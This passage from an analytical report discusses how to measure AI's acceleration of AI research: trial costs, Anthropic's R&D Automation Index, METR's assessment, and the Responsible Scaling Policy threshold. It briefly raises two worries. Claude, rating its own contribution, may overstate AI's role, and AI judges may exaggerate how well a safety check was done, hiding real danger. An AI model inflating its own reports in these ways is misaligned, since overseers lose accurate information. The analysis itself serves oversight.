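Such a study would cost $450,000 before grading if ten workers each spent three hours on each of the 300 cases, for a total of 9,000 hours at $50 an hour. A cheaper version could use one or two workers with AI and the same number without for each case, but it would estimate only the average time saved for each label. The results would apply only to the model and scaffold tested, so researchers would have to retest at least part of the sample when a much better agent appeared.

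### When a safety threshold depends on the answer

The quality of this evidence matters most when safety precautions depend on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's precautions to what its models can do, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that such acceleration may advance capabilities faster than safety, and that people may be unable to oversee the research at that pace.

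#### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does, as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate instance of Claude then rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

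By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

This index is better evidence than an exposure rating, because Claude had records of real work at the company instead of one-sentence descriptions. But it describes who does the work, not whether the work is good or the research goes faster. Claude also rated its own contribution, and if it tends to overstate AI's role, a second instance will not remove the bias. Anthropic plans to give access to its internal data to independent evaluators, who could ask staff to rate a random sample of the same tasks. If a newer Claude does the rating, it should also re-rate the old tasks, so that a change of rater is not mistaken for a change in the work.

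#### METR's assessment of acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the threshold more directly. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

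The estimate depends heavily on which models and benchmarks it includes. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether it would narrow the range.

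The threshold of 2 falls inside that range, so the public figures aren't enough to tell whether Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1 securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

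#### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratings | Which research tasks to test first | Whether AI can do them |
| Records of AI's role in finished work | How much work staff delegate | Whether the research is better or faster |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Whether staff notice a change | How large the change is |
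| Tests with clear answers | Whether a model can do those tasks | How it does on open-ended research |
| Randomized trials | Time saved on the tasks tested | The effect on overall progress |
| Rate of improvement across models | Whether progress has accelerated | How much of the acceleration AI caused |

Staff estimates are quick to collect but can be unreliable. Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a roughly 12-fold speed-up. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had actually slowed them down.

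A large speed-up on tasks may also produce a much smaller speed-up in overall progress. Cotra estimates that AI may have to speed up researchers about tenfold to double the pace of progress. Algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because progress also depends on growth in computing power for training. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so if labor and experiments matter equally, labor would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find.

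The result depends on the share of research output attributed to labor. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers would need a 6.3-fold speed-up if labor accounts for half of output, but only 3.7-fold if it accounts for 70%. Under the 50% assumption, if AI exactly halved the time for every research task, algorithms would improve only about 1.4 times as fast (√2). A company could therefore have the highest possible exposure rating for all of its research and still be well below the threshold.

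Starting precautions should require weaker evidence than ruling them out. An estimated range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a good reason to prepare for acceleration, but not to dismiss it. Similarly, a low test score in a weak scaffold doesn't show that a model is safe.

AI judges that exaggerate what a model can do may cause a false alarm, but if they exaggerate how well AI has carried out a safety check, they could hide a real danger. People outside the AI companies also have to rely on what the companies release, which *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes as patchy and voluntary.

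### What cheap ratings are good for

Ratings have three advantages that tests are unlikely to match soon. The first is breadth. Language models can rate every task in O*NET, while GDPval's published tasks cover only 208 of them. Even the MIT group, which used short written cases, needed ten months to collect grades for about a third of O*NET's tasks.

Researchers can also repeat ratings within days of a new model's release, whereas the newest model in the MIT study was almost a year old when grading ended. These ratings can at least show which jobs are worth testing properly before the results go out of date.

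The third advantage of ratings is that they can cover systems that don't exist yet, which governments and companies have to plan for but tests can't measure. The 2023 raters gave credit for software they imagined, and part of that forecast has come true. Anthropic's threshold also depends partly on expected progress, which no test of current models can measure by itself. Forecasts can be badly wrong, but researchers can keep the old ratings and check them against later tests.

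A sensible plan would be to rate every task and spend most of the testing budget on tasks where ratings are high or raters disagree. Some of the budget should go to a random sample of tasks with low ratings. In the invented results above, AI rarely halved the time E0 tasks took, but those tasks filled half of all working hours and so accounted for a fifth of the exposed work.
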